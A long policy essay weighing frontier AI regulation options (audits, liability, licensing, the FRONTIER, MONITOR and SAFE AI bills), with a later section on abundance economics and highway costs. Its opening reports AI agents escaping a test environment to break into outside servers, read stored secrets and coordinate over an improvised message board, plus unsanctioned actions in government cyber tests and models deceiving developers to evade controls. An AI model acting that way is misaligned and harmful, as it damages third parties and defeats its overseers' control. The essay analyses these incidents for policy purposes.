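A second breach in July did more damage. During a test of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also entered an environment belonging to a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company, and a user's account at another service. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists these intrusions and reports that agents also read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, stored in OpenAI's own systems.

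Hugging Face announced the breach before anyone outside OpenAI knew whose model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not learn of the hack until a week after it happened. In late August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI. A victim could also sue, but would first have to find out who was responsible.

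A licence required before release would probably not have prevented either breach. The Medicare agent was internal, and the main driver of the Hugging Face attack was a research model that OpenAI had not released. The "kill switch" that Lieu and Moran propose would not have been enough either, because staff could already stop the tests and saw no need to. On June 27 a monitoring tool alerted on-call staff to agents that were using an improvised message board to move through the network, and the staff let the evaluation continue.

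A reporting deadline would have helped, but only after the breach had happened. If Australia had required notice within 72 hours of discovery, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare breach by about August 15, nearly four weeks before it did. The rule would not have shortened the 54 days between the breach and OpenAI's internal record of it. An official contact point for such notices could also have saved part of the nine days the message took to reach the prime minister's office. An American reporting rule might not have helped Australia unless it required developers to notify foreign victims.

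An audit of the test environments would have had the best chance of preventing the Hugging Face attack. About a month before the June 27 alert, an internal OpenAI team had seen agents use the message board and reach the internet without permission. An auditor with access to those observations and the power to suspend testing could have acted weeks before the attack. The Medicare breach would have been harder to prevent, because an agent that researches medical spending probably needs access to the web. OpenAI would have had to restrict what the agent could do on other people's sites, or watch it closely enough to step in.

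Government testers have had similar trouble. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that models from Anthropic and OpenAI took 19 unsanctioned actions in the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests, including attempts to insert malicious code into an open-source project. A law that required more testing but not better containment could therefore cause more incidents.

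No one has published a total cost for the 2026 breaches. If each of the four outside victims described above spent $5 million on investigation and repairs, which is a guess, the total would be $20 million, a small sum for this industry. The incidents are stronger evidence of how often containment fails than of how bad a failure could be. They establish only a minimum frequency, since OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching old records and may have missed others.

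### An audit rule for one developer

One possible rule would make a frontier developer keep safety records, report incidents and submit to two outside audits a year. Anthropic is a convenient example of such a developer because it has published its accounts ahead of a planned stock market listing. *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (MarketWatch, 2026) puts its revenue at $16.95 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports an operating loss of $567 million. Together, these figures imply costs of about $17.5 billion for the quarter, or $70 billion a year if spending stays at that level.

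The estimates below are assumptions, deliberately on the high side. They treat all the work as new, although Anthropic already does some of it.

| Item | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Staff for records, reports and auditors' requests | 60 people at $600,000 each | $36 million |
| Outside audits | 2 at $5 million each | $10 million |
| Computing power for extra tests | Fixed budget | $20 million |
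| Lawyers and secure storage | Fixed budget | $4 million |
| **Total** | | **$70 million** |

The total of $70 million is 0.1 percent of the company's yearly spending. Even if the true figure were ten times higher, it would be 1 percent. For a company that spent $700 million a year, $70 million would be a tenth of the budget.

Now suppose that the audit holds up one release by a month. Four more assumptions give a cost:

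- Revenue without the new model would be $5.65 billion a month, the third-quarter average.
- The new model would add 20 percent to that, or $1.13 billion a month.
- Half of the added revenue would be profit, after the cost of running the model for customers.
- The delay does not postpone the next model, and sales lost during the month do not come back.

The delay then costs $565 million, about eight times as much as a year of paperwork. A delay of less than four days would cost as much as the paperwork. If the new model added only 5 percent to revenue, the month's delay would still cost $141 million, twice as much as the paperwork. The cost could also be higher than $565 million. Anthropic has $895 billion in computing commitments, according to Rijo. If it has to pay for the chips whether or not customers use them, it saves little by selling less, and the loss approaches the full $1.13 billion.

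Delay also discourages innovation more than paperwork does, because a month's delay costs more when the next model is better, while the paperwork costs the same. If each model has six months on the market before a successor replaces it, losing one month removes a sixth of the return. That is far more than the 2.6 percent tax Aghion and colleagues estimated for France. The loss is smaller if the rule delays every developer equally, because each model's successor also arrives later and customers have no faster rival to switch to.

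Two events in 2026 suggest how real delays compare with the example. On June 12 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had to disable both models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the controls about 19 days later (Stanciuc, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, 2026). Anthropic still made an operating profit of $974 million that quarter. Some customers probably switched to its other models, which stayed available. The company has since warned investors that government actions could cost it revenue (Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026).

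The other delay followed from weak safeguards. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks and held back certain larger runs until August 28. Its next model, Astra, slipped by several weeks, partly because of the pause and partly because the company wanted more time for safety work. If a month's delay costs OpenAI anything like $565 million, an audit that prevented the breach could have saved the company several times what the audit cost.

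These are costs to the company. The cost to society may be lower, because a customer who buys a rival's model in the meantime loses little, or higher, because some users would have gained more from the new model than they paid for it. Suppose the company's cost is a reasonable estimate of society's, and that a disaster would cost $100 billion. The paperwork is then worth its cost if it lowers the probability of disaster by 0.07 percentage points a year, or about 1 in 1,400. The month's delay is worth its cost if it lowers the probability by a further 0.57 points, or about 1 in 180. Someone who thinks such disasters are very unlikely could reasonably accept the audits and reject the delay.

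An audit need not delay anything if it happens while the developer is still doing its own tests. The 30 days of government access under the June 2026 order, for example, add nothing to the schedule if the developer would have spent those days testing anyway. Delay becomes expensive when the audit starts after the developer has finished, or when the auditor has too few people and a queue forms. A shortage of qualified examiners could easily cost a developer more than everything in the table. Congress could set a deadline, but an understaffed office would then have to approve models it had not properly examined.

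## Choosing how much control to place on developers

Audits are a moderate form of control. Lawsuits are weaker because they come only after harm. Stronger controls include a licensing office that can stop a release and a speed limit on AI development that can slow the whole industry. A government can combine several controls, as the main bills before Congress all do.

| Control | What triggers it | Who decides that a model is safe enough | How failure shows |
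|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Harm to someone | The developer, until a court disagrees | Victims cannot trace the harm or collect damages |
| Disclosure | A release by a covered company | The developer | Reports get vaguer as models get stronger |
| Incident reporting | An event on a legal list | The developer | Victims or journalists reveal incidents first |
| Outside audit | A date, usually once a year | The developer, with an auditor's opinion | No auditor ever fails a client |
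| Mandatory testing without a veto | A planned release | The developer, with an evaluator's results | Models come out before the results do |
| Licensing | A planned release or training run | A public body | Queues lengthen, or the office never refuses |
| Limits on capability growth | Progress or computing power above a set level | A public body | Developers move the work abroad or hide it |

### Liability, disclosure and incident reports

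Liability leaves design decisions to the developer and makes it pay for its mistakes. Under a negligence rule, a victim must prove that the company was careless, which is hard for someone who cannot see its test results. Under strict liability, the victim only has to prove that the model caused the harm. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in Congress, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

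Companies that accept new duties often ask in return for a safe harbor, a clause that protects them from lawsuits if they follow the official rules. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned against a blanket safe harbor in its review of a blueprint for frontier regulation. In its view, liability for severe harm is what would attach consequences to a developer's other duties, but the blueprint offered only a principle, and courts would need a workable standard.

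A disclosure law requires a developer to publish a safety framework, which lists the dangerous abilities the developer tests for, the results that would worry it and what it would then do. Officials can punish a company for lying about its framework or ignoring it, but usually not for having a lax one, so a cautious lawyer will advise the company to promise little. Still, disclosure is inexpensive and lets outsiders compare developers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that American and foreign rules are converging on published frameworks.

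State lawmakers shifted their focus from liability toward disclosure after California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would have let the state sue developers over catastrophic harm. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that later bills in California, New York and Michigan focused more on transparency, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047.

Incident reporting works only if the legal list covers the incidents that matter. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in its July text, has four kinds of reportable incident:

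- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.
- A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm.
- The developer loses control of the model.
- The model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The bill counts a risk as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's breach of the Australian Medicare portal did neither. The company would have had to report it only if it counted as a loss of control, which the bill doesn't define. Staff who believed they could stop the agent at any time might have decided they had never lost control of it. A better list of reportable incidents would include any unauthorized entry into someone else's computers,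 whatever the damage.

### Audits and mandatory tests

The July FRONTIER text would create two kinds of outside review. In an annual compliance audit, a third party would check whether a developer followed its own framework, so a developer with a bad framework could still pass. The largest developers would also have to retain an independent verification organization, a federally licensed private body, to judge whether their safety measures are good enough.

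Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes independent verification, argues that no legislature can write rules fast enough for this technology. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, he called for a competitive market of verifiers accountable for real-world outcomes. The weakness of this market is that developers choose their own verifiers. There are roughly five frontier developers, so a verifier that loses one client may lose a fifth of its possible customers. Verifiers could therefore compete to be lenient.

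The July bill has some defenses against this. Verifiers must show that they are independent of the industry, and they lose their licence if models they passed turn out to lack adequate protection. A verifier can keep its licence if it reported the flaw and the developer failed to fix it, which encourages frank reporting. But the threat of losing a licence works best when failures are frequent. If disasters are rare, a lenient verifier could profit for years before anyone noticed its leniency.

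Mandatory testing gives an evaluator access to the model before release. If the evaluator has no veto, the developer still decides whether to release the model, but it can no longer claim ignorance of a serious flaw the evaluator found. The Institute for Security and Technology criticized a version that lets a developer go ahead if the evaluator runs late. Under that version, an agency without the capacity to test every model on time would in practice exempt the ones it did not reach. The institute also questioned the plan to build a private testing industry from scratch, since government could probably test five companies' models faster and more independently.

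### Licensing and speed limits

Under licensing, a late evaluation delays the release instead of coming after it. Licensing is the only control in the table that keeps a dangerous model off the market before the developer or the evaluator has found the danger. It also biases officials toward delay, because an official who approves a harmful model may lose their job, while the public seldom hears about a useful model that arrived six months late.

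OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, and critics suspected it wanted to keep out competitors. A release licence would also miss internal models like those behind the 2026 breaches, unless the law also covered internal use or training.

The SAFE AI draft would go further by allowing limits on the pace of development. Hashim and colleagues report that CAISI could make developers set and obey limits on how fast capabilities grow or on what goes into making a model. It could also require a specified level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Senator Sanders wants to ban superintelligence outright, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*.

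A limit on capabilities targets the danger directly, but nobody knows exactly how capable a model will be until it is trained. Officials can check computing power in advance, but developers keep learning to get more from the same chips, so a fixed limit on computing power would allow faster progress each year. Either limit would apply only to companies subject to American law. In Gan's model of the race, foreign rivals respond by slowing down too, but less than those companies do.

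### What states and Europe already require

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026 and covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million have heavier duties, including publishing and following a safety framework. All covered developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

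New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. Neither New York nor California can require developers to get official approval before releasing a model. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that how California implements its law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the country and abroad.

California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A company of that size would probably worry more about bad publicity or a lawsuit.

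The European Union can impose much larger fines. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw the model from the European market. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of revenue, 3 percent is about $2 billion.

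The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of such models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but they don't need the Commission's approval before release. Officials can instead block a model after it is on sale, which avoids a queue for approval but may come too late to prevent a harm that happens quickly.

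### What the White House asks for

The June order and its testing framework are voluntary, so no federal rule requires a developer to show the government a model before releasing it. But Hashim and colleagues describe the administration's current approach as, in effect, approval before release.

The export controls that made Anthropic disable two models in June may help explain how a voluntary system can work like a compulsory one. A developer considering refusing a request for early access knows that officials have used export controls before. Export law is still a poor substitute for a safety law, because it concerns who gets access to a product rather than whether the product is safe.

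The president's AI task force, called the Super Intelligence Force or SI Force, adopted its charter in October and is chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In early December, it agreed on a timetable for the September accord with the six signatories, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Stan lists SpaceX, which owns xAI, instead of xAI itself.

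By December 31, 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a plan for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

No statute backs these commitments, so a company that missed the December deadline would break a promise to the president but not the law. The commitments also set no deadline for finishing an audit, and hiring the auditor is the easiest part. The first useful sign will be whether an auditor publishes a finding that its client dislikes.

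A second concern is who controls the government's testers. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in September. According to an Associated Press report carried by PBS News, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), the White House recently asked officials there to report informally to a White House office. If Congress gave the center a veto, a president could pressure it to spare a friendly company or punish a critic. That is a reason to write the grounds for refusal into law and let courts review each decision.

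### Three bills in Congress

Three serious frontier bills were on the table by December 4, 2026. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released the SAFE AI draft on December 2. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act a day later. Representative Lori Trahan had published a summary of her revised FRONTIER Act on November 19. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The comparison by Hashim and colleagues brings out these differences:

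| | FRONTIER (revised) | MONITOR | SAFE AI (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sponsors** | One Democrat | One Democrat | Two Democrats and a Republican |
| **Who evaluates** | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government staff inside the companies |
| **Before release** | No licence, no binding federal safety standards | Government approval | Government tests against federal safety standards |
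| **Limits on pace** | No | No | Yes |
| **Stronger state laws** | Survive | Survive | Survive |

Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three, partly because its tests would also apply before a company uses a model internally. Those tests would have covered the agents in the OpenAI breaches. Government staff inside the company would also have a better chance of seeing early warnings like the ones OpenAI's team noticed before the Hugging Face attack. But evaluators who spend years in a company's offices may come to think like its employees, or hope to join them.

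*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) also includes civil penalties and emergency authority to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. The commerce secretary would get this emergency authority almost at once, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months. If developers replace their models every six months, they would release three generations before then.

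FRONTIER's details are clearest in the July version, which the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out. Its duties grow with the size of the developer:

| Developer | Test over the preceding 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has begun or completed training with more than 10²⁶ operations | Report on each new model; report critical incidents |
| Large | Also over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a framework; yearly compliance audit |
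| Very large | Also over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Retain an independent verification organization |

The 36-month period applies to revenue and spending, not to training. Because the upper tiers require revenue as well as spending, a lab that spent $20 billion on research and sold nothing would fall into neither. The regulator could raise the thresholds but not lower them. This protects small companies from gradual expansion of the rule, but as training becomes more efficient, a dangerous model could need fewer than 10²⁶ operations and fall outside the law.

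Under the July text, the commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but developers would not need approval before release. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and renewing it would require a new finding. The developer could demand a fast hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. No other federal official could restrict a model on the same grounds, which would address part of the libertarian worry about open-ended power.

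Ordinary violations would cost up to $1 million a day each, and defying an emergency order up to $10 million. In the earlier example of a delayed Anthropic release, the new model earned about $19 million in profit a day. Such a company could pay one $10 million fine every day and still make a profit. The bill's stronger deterrent is that willful defiance would be a crime.

Verifiers would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This would leave a private firm to make a calculation that Jones could make only with made-up probabilities, so two honest verifiers could easily reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

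### Whether states may go further

The fight over preempting state AI laws changed FRONTIER more than any dispute about testing did. Its predecessor was the Great American AI Act, a June draft by Trahan and Jay Obernolte. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the draft would have blocked state rules on AI development but allowed rules on how people use AI. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Roll Call (2026) that it would turn a floor under state AI laws into a "federal ceiling".

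The draft was stronger than state law in some respects and weaker in others. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft's definition of a critical incident, unlike those in state laws, did not require actual harm, but it left out models that deceive their developers. Charlie Bullock thought the draft was the best federal safety framework yet proposed but harmful on balance because it would preempt state law. Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) argued for fixing the draft instead of abandoning it.

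The July bill added deception to the list of incidents and narrowed the preemption. It would still bar states from imposing new duties on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. The summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. States would keep their general laws, protections for children and rules on how businesses use AI. State attorneys general could also help enforce the federal law.

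By December, the revised bill no longer preempted stronger state laws. Obernolte, who had introduced the July version, was not formally a sponsor of the new one, though Trahan said they were still talking. The SAFE draft has a Republican sponsor without preemption, though Republican support may have depended on it before. Maloy, who represents Utah, said she wanted her state to be able to set its own safeguards.

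Obernolte and Trahan argued in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that developers and investors need a single standard so they know what the rules are, and that state attorneys general could still enforce it. This is a good argument against fifty different testing regimes, but a weaker one against the three existing frontier laws, which overlap so much that a company can meet most of their requirements with the same documents.

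Whether federal law should preempt state rules depends largely on whether Congress would keep it up to date. If it would, uniform rules save money and lose little. Otherwise, preemption locks in the first version just as models are changing fastest, so a federal minimum that states can exceed is safer. But one large state, such as California, could then set policy for the whole country, because no developer would make a separate model for it.

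The administration can also stop state laws without preemption. In Utah, a frontier AI bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator, died in the state senate after the administration sent a letter opposing it. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia then unseated a state senator.

Companies have also been drafting legislation. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that a leaked bill Anthropic circulated among lawmakers was much weaker than the July FRONTIER text. Hashim argues that the bill might even make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now. People who fear regulatory capture can take this as a warning that even the industry's most safety-minded company may write rules to suit itself.

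### The best case for a light touch

Opponents of licensing could back a performance rule, which would be better than doing nothing. Such a rule sets a result and leaves the method to the company. For instance, Congress could require developers to keep their agents out of any computer system unless the owner has given permission, during tests as well as in use. One company might comply by cutting off internet access and another by monitoring everything its agents do. Unlike a kill-switch requirement, this rule would have made OpenAI answerable for the 2026 breaches.

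Strict liability would enforce the rule, and compulsory insurance would ensure that victims could collect. Insurers would have their own reason to inspect developers, since they would pay for failures. The law would expire after, say, four years unless Congress renewed it. Any provision displacing state laws should expire with it, so that the states would regain their powers if Congress did nothing.

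Under this package, developers don't queue for approval, and officials have few favors to trade. Officials also don't have to predict which models will be dangerous, and a start-up pays little unless its products cause harm. The package works well for failures that are frequent, visible and insurable, as most of the harm from AI agents has been so far.

Light-touch rules work badly for catastrophes. No insurer could cover a $2 trillion loss, and a performance rule against starting a pandemic provides no information until it is too late. A supporter of such rules could reasonably add a narrow emergency power like the one in the July FRONTIER text, with short deadlines and a judge's involvement. The main remaining disagreement with supporters of licensing would be whether anyone would notice the danger in time without a compulsory test.

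### One release under three systems

Suppose a developer finishes training a model on March 1 and plans to release it on April 1. After several hours of work, the model's agents sometimes break into outside systems to finish a task, but the developer's own tests miss this flaw.

If the law requires only disclosure, the developer publishes its clean test results on April 1 and releases the model. On April 22 it discovers that an agent has broken into a customer's supplier. If the break-in counts as a critical incident, a California-style law gives the developer until May 7 to report it. The supplier can sue, but officials cannot suspend sales.

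With mandatory testing, an evaluator gets the model on March 1 and reports the flaw on March 25. The developer will probably fix it, since a court could later see the report. But the developer may decide that the evaluator is wrong and release the model on April 1 without a fix. If the evaluator needs until April 15, the model is released before the test is finished, and the developer learns about the flaw when millions of people are already using the product.

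With licensing, the developer has to delay the release for the repair and a second test, perhaps until May 1. The delay would be just as long if the evaluator had made a mistake and the model was sound.

A rough calculation shows when the veto is worth having. Assume that:

- One model in ten has a serious flaw that its developer misses.
- Evaluators find 70 percent of these flaws, and wrongly fail 10 percent of sound models.
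- Without a veto, developers fix 80 percent of the real flaws that evaluators report, and release on time after a false alarm.
- With a veto, every failed model is a month late, at the $565 million estimated earlier for Anthropic.

In ten releases, evaluators find 0.7 flaws on average, and developers voluntarily fix 0.56 of them. Licensing forces developers to fix the other 0.14. It also adds 1.04 months of delay, mostly because of false alarms, and this delay costs $588 million. Licensing therefore costs about $4.2 billion for each additional flaw it stops. If developers voluntarily fixed only half of the reported flaws, the cost per flaw would fall to about $2 billion.

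On these assumptions, licensing is worth adding to mandatory tests only if the average flaw that developers would otherwise ignore does billions of dollars in damage. The 2026 breaches did far less damage than that, so the argument for licensing depends on disasters that have not happened yet. It also depends on evaluators finishing on time. If they ran two weeks late on every release, the cost of stopping each additional flaw would rise from $4.2 billion to about $24 billion.

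## The abundance argument about whether government can deliver

Licensing and mandatory testing are much less worthwhile when the evaluator is late. Whether an American agency could be on time is part of a wider argument about government. The best-known statement of that argument is *Abundance* (2025), by the journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson. They claim that rich democracies lack housing, clean energy and inventions largely because rules and procedures stop people from building them. They want government to remove these obstacles and to build more itself.

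### Where the argument comes from

Thompson outlined the book's historical account in an interview with DiResta, Frazier and colleagues (2025), *Derek Thompson on Abundance and a New Political Order*. From the 1930s to the 1960s, American governments built roads, bridges and rural power lines on a huge scale. They also demolished poor neighborhoods for highways, and much of the construction damaged the environment. Reformers responded in the 1960s and 1970s with laws that let citizens demand studies and sue. Thompson credits the reformers with cleaner air and water, but thinks they also moved liberals from "a politics of building to a politics of blocking".

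One of the book's main examples is California's high-speed railway, which the state planned to finish by 2020 for $33 billion. The estimate has risen to $128 billion, partly because of long environmental reviews, according to *How Applying Abundance Thinking to AI Could Help Humanity Flourish* (Frazier, 2025). Klein and Thompson are liberals, and cases like this embarrass them because California's Democrats wanted the railway.

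Abundance advocates want more of specific things, rather than more of everything. Ezra Klein told an audience at the University of Michigan that people must first answer "an abundance of what?" and then work backwards to the obstacles (Ford School's *Author Ezra Klein explains abundance* (2025)).

Marginal Revolution's *What libertarianism has become and will become* (2020), a blog post by the economist Tyler Cowen, reaches a similar view from the free-market side. Cowen calls his position state capacity libertarianism. He blames many American failures on excess regulation, and many others on a state too weak to do jobs such as fixing traffic congestion or running a workable immigration system. He thinks a strong state need not be large or tyrannical, but warns that rapid increases in state capacity can be very dangerous, citing Germany and Japan as past examples. Econlib's *state capacity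 versus libertarianism* objects, with some justification, that Cowen asserts his eleven points with little argument.

### How reasonable steps add up

Much of the legal reasoning comes from Nicholas Bagley, a law professor at Michigan. In *The Procedure Fetish* (2019), he argues that procedures that look reasonable individually can do serious harm together. Every required study or consultation takes staff time and the attention of a few busy managers, so even a small task can hold up a large project. Delay gives opponents time to lobby, and an election may replace the officials who wanted the project. Opponents can then sue, and about one in three challenges to agency action succeeds on some ground. Agencies that fear losing write longer justifications or avoid ambitious decisions, so courts influence many decisions that never reach them.

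This is hard to fix because removing any one body's veto barely improves the odds of approval. Suppose a power line needs the consent of ten bodies, each 95 percent likely to agree. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten agree is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. With twenty bodies, it is 36 percent. Abolishing one of the twenty raises the chance only to 38 percent, and that body's defenders can truthfully say that it approves nearly everything.

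In political science, a veto point is a place where someone can stop a decision. A body with a veto often prefers to bargain. Reason's *The Abundance Agenda Promises Everything to Everyone All at Once* explains that if everyone can refuse a project, everyone will ask for something before agreeing to it. Ten concessions that each add 3 percent to the cost raise it by 34 percent in total. Klein calls the habit of loading a project with other goals "everything bagel liberalism".

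San Francisco's $1.7 million public toilet resulted partly from this habit. *The How We Need Now* (Pahlka and Greenway, 2024) describes a 2017 city ban on doing business with states that failed to support LGBTQ and abortion rights. The ban eventually covered 30 states. City staff applied for 538 waivers in a single year, and the remaining suppliers raised their prices because they faced less competition. The city also lost an LGBTQ-owned supplier after a company from a banned state bought it. The ban lasted seven years and changed no state's policy.

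Jennifer Pahlka, who helped found the U.S. Digital Service in the White House, and Andrew Greenway, a former British civil servant, call this kind of accumulation the "tyranny of tiny decisions". The Defense Department's main procurement framework, for instance, began at seven pages and now runs to more than 2,000.

Rules also become more rigid as they pass down through an organization. Civil service law requires hiring without nepotism or bias, but leaves room for judgment. When personnel offices apply it, they have applicants rate their own skills on a form, which a personnel specialist then checks literally. The expert who needs the new employee sees only the candidates who pass this screening, many of whom are simply good at filling out the form.

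Pahlka and Greenway see the same literalism in digital projects. A 2015 law on paying doctors for better care exempted practices with few Medicare patients. The Medicare agency's first interpretation would have made those practices submit a full year of data to prove they were exempt. Staff caught the mistake, but most agencies have no routine way to tell Congress that a provision isn't working. In Britain, ministers make about 3,500 small legal changes a year, which Parliament can accept or reject but not amend.

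They propose making it easier to hire good people and dismiss bad ones, cutting procedure, paying for permanent digital teams, and letting officials adjust a program as they learn from its users. They also want someone on each project with the power to decide what to leave out. Government has plenty of project managers to complete a list of tasks, but few product managers to decide what belongs on it.

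Some researchers doubt that procedure slows agencies much. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee counted federal regulations over several decades and found that agencies issued many of them, fairly quickly. Bagley replies that most of the rules they counted were routine, while the complaint is about major ones, and that an agency may issue several weak rules because it fears losing a lawsuit over a strong one. A count also can't show how many rules agencies would have issued with less procedure.

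### Evidence from highway costs

Highways make a better test because a mile of interstate is a fairly uniform product. In *Infrastructure Costs*, Brooks and Liscow (2023) compared each state's spending with the miles it opened and found that spending per new mile, after inflation, more than tripled from the 1960s to the 1980s. Differences in geography did not account for the increase, so states had apparently not just left the hardest miles until last. Wages and material prices explained little of it. States were using more labor and materials for each mile.

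Rising incomes and house prices statistically explain about half of the increase. Leah Brooks and Zachary Liscow suspect that "citizen voice", residents' new power to influence projects through lawsuits, reviews and organized protest, also contributed. The 2021 draft of *Infrastructure Costs* tests this using the number of court cases per person that mention "land use". Growth in these cases accounts for a quarter of the cost increase in one passage and 38 percent in another. Income, house prices and lawsuits rose together, so these shares overlap and can't be added together.

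The draft's best evidence for citizen voice is a change around 1970. States with higher incomes did not spend noticeably more per mile of road before then, but they did afterwards, and the relationship grew stronger through the decade. The change came just as new laws and court rulings gave residents more ways to press their demands. If rich people simply wanted better roads, the pattern should have appeared earlier.

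The 1980s section of Interstate 696 in suburban Detroit cost three times as much as the 1960s section. The later section would have split a largely Jewish community, which fought it for decades. In a compromise, the state put the road below ground level, built three 700-foot plazas over it, added noise walls and footpaths, and hired a rabbi as a consultant. The federal government paid 90 percent of the cost of interstates, so a $10 million concession cost a state only $1 million. This gave states little reason to resist such concessions, but it can't explain why costs rose around 1970, because the federal share did not change then.

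The extra spending on I-696 bought nearby residents valuable protections that people who lost their homes to earlier highways didn't get, so Brooks and Liscow leave open whether it was wasteful. Road users may not be worse off either. *Does the US have an Infrastructure Cost Problem?* (Turner, Mehrotra and Uribe, 2023) estimates that the cost of providing interstates, relative to their use, fell by almost half between 1992 and 2008, even though building a lane mile became much more expensive. But the fall came from lower interest rates and heavier traffic, not from better work by highway departments.

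Protests and lawsuits cannot fully explain high costs, because repaving an existing road is also expensive and rarely provokes either. In *Procurement and Infrastructure Costs*, Liscow, Nober and Slattery (2024) surveyed highway officials and contractors about a standard job, resurfacing five miles of a two-lane road, and compared the answers with what each state paid for resurfacing. In the table, a "typical gap" is one standard deviation, a measure of how far states differ from the average.

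| Difference | Cost per mile |
|---|---|
| One more company bids | 8.3% lower |
| State employs more highway staff per resident, by a typical gap | 16% lower |
| State does more to find bidders, by a typical gap | 17.6% lower |
| Respondents report higher consultant costs, by a typical gap | Almost 20% higher |

Understaffed departments hire consultants to draw up plans, which contractors complain lack detail. Contractors bid higher on vague plans to cover the risk. If the plan then changes during construction, the state has to renegotiate with a company it can't easily replace. Each additional change order is associated with about $25,000 in higher costs per lane-mile.

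These are correlations, as Liscow and colleagues stress. Most of the practices in their survey had no clear relationship with cost, and testing many practices on 50 states will turn up a few relationships by chance. Good management overall may also explain why a state has both more engineers and cheaper roads.

California provides stronger evidence because its records identify the engineers on each project. Liscow, Slattery and Nober (2025), in *State Capacity and Infrastructure Costs*, studied about 1,700 projects. They measured an engineer's quality by how much more the engineer earned than the job title and year would predict. Projects headed by an engineer at the 75th percentile of quality cost 14 percent less than those headed by one at the 25th, a difference of $384,000 on a median project. A better engineer at the construction site reduced total costs only when the project head was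 also good, which suggests that most of the waste is already in the plans when construction begins.

They also found that when an additional 1 percent of a district's engineers retired, the average project cost 4.3 percent more and took 12 days longer. Many engineers retire soon after they qualify for a pension, regardless of how projects are going, so this is closer to a natural experiment than the comparison of engineers. But the effect on the median cost was only about half as large and could be due to chance. A few expensive projects may account for much of the increase in the average.

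Liscow and colleagues estimate that an engineer one standard deviation better saves California about $749,000 a year. The average project head costs $154,000 in pay and benefits, and senior engineers in private firms earn $210,000 to $380,000. Even if the true savings were only a third of the estimate, the state could match the top private salary for such an engineer and save slightly more than the raise would cost.

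### Two failures and two successes

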